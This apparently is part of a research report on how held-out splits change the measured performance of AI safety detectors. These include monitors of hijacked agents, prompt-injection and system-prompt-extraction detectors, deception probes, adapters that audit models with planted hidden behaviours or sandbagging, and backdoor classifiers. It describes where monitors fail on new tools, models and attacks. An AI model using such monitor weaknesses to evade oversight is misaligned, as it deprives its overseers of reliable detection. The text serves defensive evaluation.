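| Three sources held out | 0.665 |

On the held-out sources, the detector still caught 95.6% of malicious Skills, but it wrongly flagged 62.4% of benign ones (340 of 545), up from about 10% on the random split. A developer who checked only the share of malicious Skills caught would have missed this increase.

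The source of the benign training data probably explains much of this. By Wang and colleagues' counts, about 97% of the benign Skills left for training came from a single source, while the malicious ones came from many. The detector could therefore learn the style of that source's benign Skills and flag anything written differently. Class balancing reduced the false alarm rate to 43.3% and raised macro-F1 to 0.710, but a large gap remained.

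The 62.4% false-alarm rate comes mostly from one unfamiliar source, which supplied 455 of the 545 benign test Skills and 293 of the false alarms. Holding out different sources could easily give a different rate.

Wang and colleagues also ran three existing scanners without training them on the benchmark. Two flagged about 1% or less of the benign Skills, but one caught only 2.5% of the malicious Skills and the other caught none. The third caught 25.3% of the malicious Skills but flagged 49.9% of the benign ones. None of the detectors they tested combined a high catch rate with a low false-alarm rate on the held-out sources.

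### Held-out tools

Organisations keep connecting their agents to new tools, so a detector of hijacked agents will often have to process calls to tools absent from its training data. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured the effect using AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic sessions. The sessions cover email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine, and use 103 tools, each of which appears in only one of these domains.

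They define *tool coverage* as

κ = (test calls whose tool occurs in training) / (all test calls).

A tool counts as occurring in training if at least one benign training session calls it. If the test sessions contain 200 calls and 150 of them are to tools that occur in training, coverage is 0.75. A split with coverage of 1 is transductive with respect to tools, and one with coverage of 0 is fully inductive. Because the measure counts calls, a new tool lowers coverage more if agents use it often.

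Three of their detectors differ in how much they rely on tool names:

- The behaviour model is a logistic regression on ten features, such as the number of calls and the length of the responses. It does not use the names of individual tools.
- The combined model adds a count of the calls to each tool known from training.
- The sequence model is a recurrent neural network that reads the tool names in order, along with the ten behaviour features.

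Abbasi and colleagues trained each detector once and set its threshold to flag 80% of the attacked sessions in training. They then replaced a growing share of the tool names in the test sessions with an "unknown" marker. Everything else in the sessions stayed the same, so any change in the score came from losing the names.

| Detector | AUROC, coverage 1 | AUROC, coverage 0 | False alarms, coverage 1 | False alarms, coverage 0 |
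|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| Combined | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 0.674 | 5% | 74% |

The detectors' ranking at zero coverage is the exact reverse of their ranking at full coverage, so a developer who chose the best one at full coverage would have picked the worst one for new tools. The combined model's AUROC fell steadily as coverage dropped, to 0.853 at a coverage of 0.775, 0.825 at 0.483 and 0.800 at 0.225. It was level with the behaviour model once about half the calls went to unknown tools. The sequence model lost its lead over the combined model between coverages of 0.775 and 0.483.

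### Why unknown tools reverse the ranking

The combined model ends up worse than the behaviour model because it receives an input that it did not learn to handle in training. Losing the tool names should, by itself, only remove its advantage. The combined model adds a contribution from behaviour, a contribution from the tool counts and a constant to get the log-odds of an attack. If a session uses only unknown tools, every tool count is zero, so the tool contribution is the same for all such sessions.

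When Abbasi and colleagues held out a whole domain with all its tools, this contribution was between 1.65 and 1.90, a level that only 11% to 15% of training sessions reached. It multiplies the estimated odds of an attack by between five and seven, so many benign sessions cross the threshold. Every session gets the same amount, so the contribution can't change the ranking. The ranking gets worse because the model learned its behaviour weights together with its tool weights. The behaviour weights work well in combination with the tool counts, but on their own they work worse than the weights of a model trained on behaviour alone.

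The sequence model has an embedding for each known tool and one for "unknown". No training session contains an unknown tool, so the model had no examples from which to learn the "unknown" embedding. When a domain was held out, the tool names raised the log-odds for negative sessions by an average of 6.5 compared with training, which multiplies the odds by more than 600.

*Dropout*, which hides some inputs at random during training, gives the model examples with unknown tools. Abbasi and colleagues replaced each tool name in the sequence model's training data with "unknown" with probability 0.2. The model's AUROC at zero coverage rose from 0.674 to 0.794, and its false alarm rate stayed between 5% and 7% at every level of coverage. At full coverage its AUROC was 0.943, with no measurable loss from dropout. For the combined model, they added a copy of the training data with every tool count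 set to zero, and it then performed almost as well as the behaviour model in the held-out domains.

Dropout limits how much unknown tools hurt the sequence model, but it can't make their names informative. In all five held-out domains, the behaviour model still ranked sessions better than the sequence model with dropout.

A detector can avoid the untrained input by using text descriptions of the calls. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested converts the text of each call into numbers with a pretrained language model, so a new tool's name is just more text. When each domain was held out in turn, its AUROC ranged from 0.904 to 0.959. But its threshold did not work reliably on the held-out domains. In banking it caught only 34.5% of attacks, and in web browsing its false-alarm rate rose from 0.1% to 10.6%. A developer may therefore need to reset a detector's threshold for new tools even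 when its AUROC stays high.

The complete reversal may be less common outside AgentDrift, where no two domains share a tool. On recorded sessions from the AgentDojo benchmark, the combined model did not consistently score below the behaviour model when one group of tasks was held out at a time. Rankings still change in other settings. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) found that no single type of prompt detector was best on all its test sets. Transformers did best overall, but a simple word-based model remained competitive on a benchmark of benign prompts that resemble attacks.

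### Transfer to a second benchmark

Abbasi and colleagues then took the detectors trained on AgentDrift and tested them on 2,294 hijacked and 392 benign sessions from AgentDojo. As a control, they trained the same types of detector on AgentDojo and tested them on held-out tasks. The table shows AUROC on the AgentDojo sessions.

| Detector | Trained on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
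| Behaviour | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Text of each call, as numbers | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word frequencies | 0.520 | 0.996 |

No detector trained on AgentDrift did measurably better than chance on AgentDojo. The control shows that AgentDojo's sessions can be told apart, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the low scores.

New tools can't account for all of this loss. Tool coverage was only 0.075, but the combined model had scored 0.787 on AgentDrift at zero coverage, and the behaviour model doesn't use tool names. The two benchmarks also differ in how their developers produced the sessions, built the attacks and defined a hijacking. Abbasi and colleagues changed all of these at once, so they can't tell which one caused the failure.

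In both benchmarks, particular words or phrases indicate a session's label. In AgentDrift, the token "2026" occurs in 74% of benign training sessions but only 5% of attacked ones, because of the templates used to generate the data. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases occur in 99.6% of hijacked sessions and in none of the benign ones. The word-frequency model could therefore score 0.999 on AgentDrift and 0.996 when trained and tested on AgentDojo, even though almost nothing it learned from AgentDrift helped on AgentDojo.

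AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta that Abbasi and colleagues did not train on either benchmark, did much better. It uses a language model to judge whether an agent's latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. It receives the tool names and arguments but not the tools' responses. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. On AgentDrift, the Llama version scored 0.856, slightly below the combined model's 0.879, so a comparison on AgentDrift alone would have favoured the combined model, even though it failed to transfer.

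AgentDojo was probably not entirely new to the monitor. Meta had evaluated the same prompt on it, and both language models came out after AgentDojo did, so their pretraining data may have included it. Even with a high AUROC, most alerts can be false when attacks are rare. With its standard decision rule, the Llama version flagged 90.0% of hijacked sessions and 17.3% of benign ones. If 20 sessions in 1,000 were hijacked, it would catch 18 of them and raise about 170 false alarms.

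### When holding out entities costs little

In several of these evaluations, detectors lost almost no performance when the training and test sets shared no entities. A detector may have learned something general, but the entity may also have carried no useful information, or the test may have contained another shortcut.

Each AgentDrift session takes place in a fictional "world" with its own user, company, contacts and date. In the standard split, 99.3% of test sessions share a world with a training session. Abbasi and colleagues made five new splits with no shared worlds and found no measurable fall in AUROC in any of 25 comparisons. The behaviour, combined and sequence models receive none of the names in a world, so they couldn't memorise them. The word-frequency model does receive the names, but masking them changed its AUROC by at most 0.001. This is good evidence that a session's world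 doesn't give away its label in AgentDrift. It doesn't show that the word-frequency model generalises, since its performance fell to chance on AgentDojo.

Held-out tasks made little difference in AgentDrift either. On 35 new tasks, the combined model's AUROC rose by 0.023 and the sequence model's fell by 0.020, but neither change was distinguishable from zero. If the intervals account for differences in task difficulty, the sequence model's loss could be as large as 0.054. A logistic regression on tool counts alone scored 0.788 on new tasks and 0.777 on the standard split, whereas Zavrak's metadata detector lost 0.258.

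This difference is most likely due to how the two benchmarks assign tools to tasks. In RAS-Eval, different tasks use different tools, so tool names help to identify the task. In AgentDrift, all tasks in a domain draw on the same set of tools, so the names identify only the domain. Coverage also stayed at 1 when Abbasi and colleagues held out tasks. Their null result therefore applies to new tasks with familiar tools, and may not hold for tasks that use new tools.

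A different explanation applies to detectors that check whether a described case breaks a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested a probe on cases from 20 areas of regulation. Although 68% of the test cases shared a rule with the training data, limiting the test to rules absent from training made almost no difference to the AUROC (0.962 versus 0.956).

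Sadhu and colleagues found that the probe barely uses the rule. Deleting the rule, or replacing it with an unrelated one, left accuracy unchanged for the probe and for all the specialised safety models they tested. One of those models correctly identified the relevant clause more than 90% of the time, yet seldom changed its verdict when they replaced the clause with one that permitted the conduct. They call this *rule blindness*. A detector that ignores the rule loses no accuracy when the rule is new, so the null result is very weak evidence that the probe can apply new rules.

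Sadhu and colleagues tested that ability directly by pairing two rules with two scenarios so that neither the rule nor the scenario alone predicted the label. A model that reasoned step by step passed this test, but the fast detectors failed it. Varying the rule within a scenario revealed a weakness that had not shown up when rules were held out.

The same kind of probe did lose accuracy on new data sources. Sadhu and colleagues tested it on 11 datasets. Its mean AUROC was 0.849 when they calibrated it on the same dataset they tested it on, and 0.728 when they held that dataset out. A simple word-based model also averaged 0.728 on the held-out datasets. When they held out all the safety datasets at once, or all the compliance datasets, performance fell to about chance.

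Detectors can also lose almost no accuracy on attack families held out of training. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, built AdvGuard, which detects attempts to extract a *system prompt*, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a language model. They left one attack family out of training at a time and tested AdvGuard on it. On average it caught 99.98% of the attacks, with no false alarms.

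AdvGuard's inputs help to explain this result. Its first stage classifies the text of each query, but its final stage receives only a graph of how similar the queries in a session are to one another, so that stage can't memorise the wording of an attack family. The result supports the claim that the families tested leave a similar pattern across a session. Recognising that shared pattern is a real form of generalisation, but the result is weaker evidence about families that leave a different pattern.

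The 99.98% is also higher than many of the results in the main evaluation, which did not hold families out. In that evaluation, Nayan and colleagues mixed attacks with several kinds of ordinary queries, and AdvGuard caught between 91.14% and 100% of the attacks. New families are unlikely to be easier to detect than familiar ones, so the two tests probably differ in other ways, and the gap between their scores would not measure the effect of novelty. AdvGuard's first stage uses a language model fine-tuned on a broad collection of extraction attempts. Unless that collection also excluded the held-out family, the family was new only to the later stages.

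## What if the unseen entity is itself an AI model?

Most of the tests in the previous section held out tasks, tools or data sources, but not the AI model whose behaviour the detector assessed. In RAS-Eval, for instance, one model produced every attacked session. But developers often build a safety test on the models they have, then apply it to the next one, which may write and represent information differently.

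### Text and images from new generators

A detector of AI-made text or images learns from the output of particular models, called *generators*. It may therefore learn patterns in their output that later generators don't produce.

*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) tested detectors on text from GPT-5.2, which came out after both training datasets were complete. The best classifier trained on one dataset missed 23.25% of this text, while the best one trained on the other missed 3.42%. A detector's performance on a new generator can therefore depend heavily on its training data. The test contained no human writing, so it didn't measure false alarms, and a detector that labelled everything as AI-written would have scored perfectly.

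*READER* (2026) held out four generators: Claude Haiku 3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-4. Each continued passages that people had written, including student essays, a kind of text also absent from training. The paper reports that supervised detectors become much less accurate when either the generator or the kind of text is new. Its main comparison therefore uses detectors adapted to the target data, so it does not show how they handle unfamiliar text.

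Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) collected 1.43 million images for *REALIS*, some real and the rest from 42 generators. They based each prompt on a real image so that a detector couldn't succeed by noticing that the fake images showed different subjects. Some generators appear in the training, validation and test sets, and others in only some of these. A further set, Expert, contains images chosen to be hard. The table shows AUROC for four detectors, as released and after training on REALIS. The Expert scores cover only that set's open generators.

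| Detector | Validation, as released | Expert, as released | Validation, after training | Expert, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | 0.536 | 0.547 | 0.975 | 0.851 |
| DRCT | 0.741 | 0.656 | 0.963 | 0.826 |
| SPAI | 0.794 | 0.737 | 0.948 | 0.827 |
| UFD | 0.546 | 0.440 | 0.940 | 0.823 |

The trained detectors lose between 0.12 and 0.14 on the Expert set, but unfamiliar generators probably don't explain all of this loss. The released versions of DRCT and SPAI, which had not trained on REALIS, still lost 0.085 and 0.057. (The other two released detectors were too close to chance to be informative.) Gushchin and colleagues also tracked the average score of released detectors as they built the Expert set. It fell from 0.826 to 0.809 when they matched the fake images more closely to real ones, and then to 0.723 when they kept only the hardest generators.

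Whether a generator appeared in the training data also did not explain how hard its images were to detect. Playground v2.5 was absent from training but was easier to detect than several generators that were included. Across the seven open generators in the Expert set, average AUROC varied by about 0.31, compared with 0.05 across types of image content. A score on one or two held-out generators therefore depends heavily on which ones the evaluator picked.

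The order in which generators were released also matters. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) points out that many benchmarks hold out generators regardless of age, whereas a deployed detector has to deal with generators newer than those it was trained on. *AI-GenBench* (Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by putting 36 generators in historical order, training detectors on the earlier ones and testing them on the next.

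Newer detectors can score well on unfamiliar generators, but a high score doesn't by itself show that the gap has narrowed. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026) built the detector FOX from DINOv3, a vision model pretrained on images alone. They trained only a small set of added weights, for at most one pass through the data, and used the score on a separately collected dataset to decide when to stop. This worked better than using the score on images like those in training, which supports their view that further training teaches a detector the fingerprints of particular generators.

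FOX had a mean AUROC of 0.974 across 14 generators it was not trained on. To tell how much its performance drops on new generators, we would also need its score on familiar ones, measured on comparable images.

A good AUROC on a new generator doesn't guarantee that the detector's default threshold will work. On one generator in REALIS, a detector with an AUROC of about 0.92 flagged only 35% of the fake images at its default threshold.

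### Why a probe has to be refitted for each model

A linear probe is harder to apply to a new model than a detector of AI-made images is. The detector can process an image from any generator, but the probe takes a model's internal activations as input, and each position in the list of activations can mean something different in another model.

Suppose a probe has weights of 2 and −1 on two hidden units. If their activations are 3 and 1, its score is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, which indicates deception. Another model could compute exactly the same outputs with the two units swapped. Its activations would be 1 and 3, so the same probe would give it a score of −1. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, note that randomised training is as likely to produce one order as another.

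More generally, write the probe's score as w · h, where w is the list of weights and h the list of activations. If a second model's activations are Rh, where R is a reordering or a rotation, the probe needs the weights Rw to give the same scores. Finding R requires studying the second model. The activations of separately trained models also aren't related by an exact reordering or rotation, and if their layers have different widths, the old probe can't be applied at all.

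Researchers therefore usually refit the probe, as Fomin did for each of the four language models in his leave-one-dataset-out study. The test of a refitted probe is transductive with respect to the model and at best inductive with respect to the scenario. This is the right test if developers will refit the probe on every new model, as they would calibrate a monitor on each new patient. But refitting requires labelled examples of deception from the new model. If developers get these by telling the model to lie, the test doesn't show whether the probe would detect deception that nobody requested.

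*Rift* (2026) trained a probe on one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using honest and false answers about one subject (geography, science or history), then tested it on the other two. The AUROC was 1.0 for every combination. However, the same template produced the lies in all three subjects, and the paper warns that the probe may have learned to recognise the template. It suggests a stricter test that trains the probe on one format of deception and tests it on another. The existing result is inductive for the subject but transductive for the template and the model, which were the same in training and testing.

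Changing the type of deception makes the task harder. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variance in their performance, far more than the training data or the layer. Choosing the best single probe for all types of deception raised AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best one for each type raised it by 0.108. The second figure is optimistic because it comes from choosing each probe after seeing the test results. In experiments on synthetic data, probes matched to a type of deception known in advance often beat the baseline, but that doesn't help with a type nobody has anticipated.

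### Audits of held-out models

Some auditing tools carry over to new models if the models are built on the same base model. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a base model to plant a known behaviour in each, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained an *introspection adapter*, a small set of extra weights that makes any of these copies describe its planted behaviour. To audit a new copy, they added the adapter and asked the copy about itself.

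On the base model Qwen3-14B, an adapter trained on seven categories of behaviour gave a correct description in 64.4% of answers when the behaviour was new but resembled those in training. The rate was about 10% on *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of 56 models spanning 14 concerning behaviours, such as secretly favouring one country's interests. These models were also trained not to confess. Neither test used models from the adapter's training, so holding out models did not by itself determine how hard the test was. Adding categories to the training set raised the rate on the first test steadily from 20.5%, but the rate on *AuditBench* stopped improving after five categories.

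A larger base model, Llama 3.3 70B, gave better results. An AI agent with access to the adapter identified the planted behaviour in 59% of its AuditBench investigations, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. An investigation counted as a success if any of ten guesses was correct. The adapter still tends to raise false alarms by reporting behaviours from its training set when a model has none of them. On two models trained to *sandbag* (deliberately underperform), the adapter mentioned sandbagging in 33.0% of its answers, compared with 15.8% on AuditBench models that don't sandbag.

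Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) found in *WaXup* that a similar adapter memorised its 520 training models. Its score on AuditBench had stopped rising by the time it had seen each model about 18 times. They created extra training models by averaging the weights of existing pairs and combining their descriptions. This raised the rate of correct answers by 4.7 percentage points, or 31%, which implies an increase from about 15% to 20%. The gain was only 0.36 points on the group of AuditBench models that had proved hardest to audit.

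Another of their tests shows why "held-out model" is an incomplete description of a split. For each of 90 language tasks, such as translation between two particular languages, they fine-tuned one model on each half of the data, then put one model in the training set and the other in the test set. Even without the averaging method, the adapter's descriptions received average grades between 3.9 and 4.6 out of 5. This split is inductive with respect to the fine-tuned model but transductive with respect to the task.

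The same issue arises with *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger. Huster and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise backdoored models from their weights. In one round of TrojAI, a US government research programme, the classifier achieved an AUROC of 0.99 on held-out models. In another round, where the test models came from a different distribution and had different triggers, it achieved only 0.52. The best competing method scored 0.93 in that round, so detection was still possible.

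New triggers alone don't always cause failure. Huster and colleagues trained the classifier on small image models with one type of trigger and tested it on models with another. Its AUROC was between 0.83 and 1.00 when they first sorted the weights by size, so that the order of the hidden units no longer mattered, and between 0.45 and 0.63 when they didn't.

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes tests in which evaluators ran detectors from each of three image rounds on models from the other two. One team's detector did well on its own round but poorly on the rounds before and after. Another team's later entries worked across more rounds, which suggests that exposure to more kinds of model can help detectors generalise.

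### Siblings are weak test cases

A model's *lineage* is the chain of earlier models that developers derived it from, for instance by fine-tuning. Models with a common ancestor tend to behave alike. *TokenPrint* (2026) measures this similarity with a fingerprint based on the tokens each model predicts, corrected for the overlap expected by chance.

| Relationship | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| One model fine-tuned from the other (three cases) | 0.332 |
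| Same lineage group | 0.276 |
| Successive generations | 0.248 |
| Unrelated | 0.166 |

The resemblance extends to the weights. Without sorting the weights, Huster and colleagues' classifier had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on every architecture in a TrojAI round where all the models came from pretrained bases. In a competition where all the models started from random weights, its AUROC without sorting ranged from 0.44 to 1.00. The tasks and backdoors also differed, but sorting raised the low scores for the randomly initialised models to at least 0.87 and mostly lowered the scores for the pretrained ones. This supports their explanation that models fine-tuned from one base keep their units in roughly the same order.

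Models that share a lineage are therefore similar, and testing on one model after training on its sibling is like testing on a near-copy of a scam template. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), which studies how to predict models' performance, includes an experiment on 143 models from the Qwen2.5-7B family, with 105 for training, 20 for development and 18 for testing. All 18 test models are absent from the training set, but the result is weak evidence of how well the predictions would work for models from another family.

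A list of held-out models can be less varied than it looks. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) tests text detectors on five unseen models: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, TinyLlama (which uses Llama 2's design) and two versions of Qwen2.5. These are arguably closer to two families than to five independent cases.

Even models from different families are not fully independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in one dataset, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With three wrong answers available, they would do so a third of the time by chance. Agreement was higher for models from the same company and for more accurate models, so newer models may be less independent than older ones. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.67 within families of vision-language models and 0.53 between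 families. It calculated that 17 models from eight families carried the statistical weight of fewer than three independent models.

Related models can differ in how easy they are to detect. In REALIS, Kandinsky 5 and Z-Image-Turbo were harder to detect than FLUX.1-dev, even though they share a component with it, and a faster version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large was easier to detect than the original.

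Testing a tool on sibling models, fine-tuned from the same base, is appropriate if the tool will only examine siblings. Boëlle and colleagues describe a company that trains an adapter once for each base model, then uses it to audit every fine-tuned version. They note that such tools, including those in *Activation Oracles* (2025), which describe a model's activations in words, are tied to one base model. A new base would need a new tool, and good results with the old tool don't show that the new one will work.

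### What four or five families can show

Suppose an evaluator has five families that really are independent. The evaluator holds out each in turn, and the detector's AUROCs are 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84 and 0.72. The mean is 0.86 and the standard deviation is 0.088. If scores vary between families roughly according to a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the average over all such families is

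0.86 ± 2.78 × 0.088 / √5,

or about 0.75 to 0.97. The multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five scores give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

A developer usually wants to know how the detector will do on the next family, which is less certain than the average. The interval for a single new family is

0.86 ± 2.78 × 0.088 × √(1 + 1/5),

which runs from 0.59 to above 1, the maximum possible AUROC. The detector could therefore be excellent on the next family or barely better than chance. Testing thousands more records from the same five families would hardly narrow this interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between families.

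A cruder estimate doesn't assume a normal distribution. If the next family is equally likely to fall anywhere in the difficulty ranking, the chance that it will be harder than all five tested families is one in six. With four tested families, it is one in five.

A perfect record on a few families is also weak evidence that a detector works on nearly all families. If a detector works on a share p of all families, its chance of passing on five out of five is p^5, which is 5% when p is 0.55. Five passes therefore show, at the 95% confidence level, only that the detector works on at least 55% of families. Four passes show only that it works on at least 47%. An evaluator would need 29 passes in a row to show that it works on at least 90%.

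Having so few families also makes it hard to compare detectors. If two detectors are equally good, one will beat the other on all five families in 2 of the 32 possible outcomes, or 6.25%, so counting wins can't reach the conventional 5% threshold with four or five families. A single clear failure is more informative because it disproves a claim that the detector works on every family.

All these calculations assume that the next family is a random draw from the same population as the tested families. A developer's next model is usually more capable than any of the tested ones, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

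## How do you design an inductive split for a safety evaluation?

An evaluator should start with the claim the score has to support, because that claim determines which entities to hold out. Suppose a company sells a monitor that reads the record of an AI agent's finished run, including the tools the agent called, and flags the run if an attacker seems to have hijacked the agent. The company has 10,000 recorded runs from 10 organisations, which use 100 tools between them. Half of the runs contain an attack, and the attacks fall into 20 families with 250 runs each.

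### From a claim to a held-out unit

The claim "The monitor works on unseen data" is too vague to test. Suppose the company instead claims that the monitor will catch at least 90% of attacks and flag at most 5% of ordinary runs over the next year at the 10 organisations that already use it. The company can then check, for each kind of entity, whether the monitor will encounter new ones during that year.

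| Kind of entity | New in deployment? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | No, the customers stay the same | Allow in both training and test |
| Tool | Often, because customers keep connecting new ones | Hold out |
| Attack family | Often, because attackers invent new ones | Hold out |

If the company wanted to sell to an eleventh organisation, it would be making a different claim and would need a second test that leaves out one organisation at a time. It could hold out a fifth of each of the three kinds of entity at once, but only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of the combinations would then be new in all three. DataSAIL, the splitting software from Joeres and colleagues, handles at most two kinds of entity.

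In *Critical evaluation of drug response prediction models with DrEval*, Bernett, Iversen and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to models that predict how cancer cells respond to drugs. The data come from cell lines, which are tumour cells grown in a laboratory. They hold out cell lines when the goal is personalised medicine, because each patient will be new to the model. They hold out tissue types when the goal is to find new uses for existing drugs, and drugs when the goal is to design new ones. They accept a random split only when the goal is to fill in missing measurements.

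The company should still run a random split, with the same number of runs in the training set, to see how much familiarity with the tools contributes to the score. The fairest comparison takes one tool at a time and scores two monitors on its runs, one trained on other runs of that tool and one not. Abbasi and colleagues did this with whole domains. On medical sessions, their sequence model had an AUROC of 0.916 when training included the medical domain and 0.639 when it didn't. Comparing the lower score with an average over all domains would have mixed the effect of novelty with the difficulty of medical sessions.

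### Records with a common ancestor

Suppose the company's staff wrote a few hundred attack prompts and used a language model to paraphrase each one several times. If one paraphrase is in the training set and another is in the test set, the test attack is hardly new. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, addressed this by grouping all paraphrases and disguised versions of each source prompt before the split, then putting each group entirely in one part of the data.

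The company can do the same if it gives each source prompt an identifier and copies it to everything derived from that prompt. Repeated attempts at one task also need a shared identifier, as do duplicate exports of the same log. If staff adapted two attack families from the same source, the company should treat them as one family.

Sometimes you don't know which examples share an origin. Criminals often build phishing websites from a shared kit, for example, but datasets seldom record which kit. *PhreshPhish* (2025) therefore drops any test site that is too similar to a training site. It uses locality-sensitive hashing, which finds likely matches without comparing every pair.

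Someone still has to decide how similar two entities can be before they must be kept on the same side of the split. *ReLaG* (2026) notes that researchers usually set this threshold by convention. Retraining the model at several thresholds and seeing how the score changes is more informative, but it takes more computation. *Refnd* (2026) found that tools that take shortcuts to save computing time can put very similar sequences in different clusters, so the company should search for similar pairs again after the split.

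### Runs that call several tools

If every run called only one tool, the company could put all of a tool's runs on the same side of the split. But suppose one run calls the calendar and email, a second calls email and payments, and a third calls payments and a web browser. The first and third share no tool, but each shares one with the second, so all three have to go on the same side.

Such links can quickly join almost everything. If each run called two of the 100 tools at random, then after 230 runs only about one tool would remain unused (100 × 0.98^230), and the others would very probably form a single group, leaving no separate groups to divide between training and test.

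Using two kinds of link makes it more likely that most items will end up in one group. Zheng and Xu (2026), in *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora*, measured this in six collections of instructional text, including Doc2Dial, which contains passages from government service documents. When they linked Doc2Dial passages with nearly identical wording, the largest group held 1.3% of the passages. When they linked passages from the same document, it held 1.6%. When they used both kinds of link, it held 98.8%. The company could have the same problem if it groups runs by both shared tools and shared attack prompts.

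The number of groups can hide this, so Zheng and Xu also calculate an effective number,

N_eff = 1 / (p_1² + p_2² + … + p_m²),

where p_j is the share of records in group j. Ten equal groups give 10. Doc2Dial still had 18 groups after the merger, but an effective number of only 1.02. Merging links doesn't always have this effect, and in another of the six collections the largest group held only 1.5%. Guvenilir and Doğan had met the problem earlier with pairs of drugs and proteins, in *How to approach machine learning-based prediction of drug/compound–target interactions*, and had to break up the giant group before they could split the data.

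The company can deal with this problem in several ways. We can compare them by assuming that every run calls three different tools, all combinations are equally common, and the company holds out 20 tools.

It could discard every run that mixes known and held-out tools. About 5,080 runs call only known tools and 4,850 are mixed, which leaves about 70 for the test. Those 70 would also be unrepresentative, because a customer who connects a new tool will usually keep using the old ones.

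Holding out a whole domain, such as every payment tool, loses far fewer runs if agents seldom combine tools from different domains. But the tasks and typical attacks then change along with the tools, so the company couldn't tell which change lowered the score. It would also have only a handful of domains to test.

A third option is to replace the names of the held-out tools with "unknown" in the test runs. This discards nothing and isolates the effect of the names. For the sequence model that Abbasi and colleagues tested, masking was a good substitute for holding out a domain. The model's AUROC was 0.674 with every name masked and between 0.639 and 0.736 with a domain held out. But masking doesn't make a tool really new to a monitor that reads the tools' responses, because the text is still in a familiar format.

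The company's monitor reads the responses, so the company chooses a fourth option, which is to train only on runs whose tools are all known and test on every run with at least one new tool. This removes about half the runs from training but discards none, and it matches how new tools arrive in practice.

### Known or new tool, known or new attack family

The company reserves 20 tools and four attack families for the test, and another 10 tools and two families for validation. That leaves 70 tools and 14 families for training. It also keeps back a fifth of the runs that would otherwise be in training, in order to test familiar cases. If attacks are spread evenly over the tools, the test set contains these numbers of runs:

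| | Known attack family | New attack family | Ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known tools only | 237 | 339 | 339 |
| At least one new tool | 1,722 | 492 | 2,460 |

About 2,300 runs remain for training, so the random split should use 2,300 as well. In the second row, tool coverage is about 0.52.

The four cells for attacks correspond to the classes of protein pairs described earlier, and each tests the monitor in a different situation. When the tools and attack families are both known, the monitor gets new runs of familiar kinds, so a low score means it fails even without new tools or families. The cell with known tools and new families tests whether it can detect a new kind of attack in a familiar setting. The cell with new tools and known families covers the case where a customer has connected a new tool and attackers are using an old method on it. In the last cell, both the tools and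 the families are new.

An evaluator who compares only pairs where both entities appeared in training with pairs where both are new can't tell which kind of novelty caused a drop in performance. *PCIM-DTA*, which predicts how strongly drugs bind to proteins, compares a "warm" random split with a "cold-both" split in which the drug and the protein are both new. It adds a third split that groups drugs by chemical scaffold, which gives some separate evidence about new drugs.

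Ordinary runs have no attack family, so the table has two false-alarm rates instead of four. To calculate an AUROC for an attack cell, the company should compare the attacks in that cell with the ordinary runs in the same row.

The company should also include ordinary runs that resemble attacks, such as an employee forwarding a phishing email to the security team, and report the false-alarm rate on them separately. The combined model that Abbasi and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 12% of benign sessions, but 39% of harmless sessions designed to resemble attacks. Shire and Kim found that a detector with an F1 above 0.98 on its ordinary test set flagged about a third of harmless prompts on security-related topics.

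One round tests only four new families. The company can run five rounds, holding out different tools and families each time, so that each of the 100 tools and 20 families is held out once.

### Validation entities and the threshold

The monitor scores each run, and the company chooses a threshold above which it flags a run. A threshold chosen on familiar tools will suit familiar tools, so the company should use the validation tools and families to choose the threshold and every other setting. For a false-alarm rate of 5% on the 848 ordinary validation runs, it sets the threshold at a score that 42 of them exceed.

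The validation entities must also differ from the test entities. If the company tries 30 versions of the monitor on the test tools and keeps the best, some of that version's apparent success will be luck with those 20 tools. Bernett, Iversen and colleagues likewise require that, in a test for new patients, no test cell line was used for training or tuning.

Thresholds chosen on the training or test data tend to look better than they are. Abbasi and colleagues chose one that caught 80% of the attacks in the training data, but their sequence model caught only 68% in the standard test set, where all the tools were familiar. Liu set thresholds for a 1% false-alarm rate on the same harmless inputs used in the test, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors because a company would have to choose its threshold in advance.

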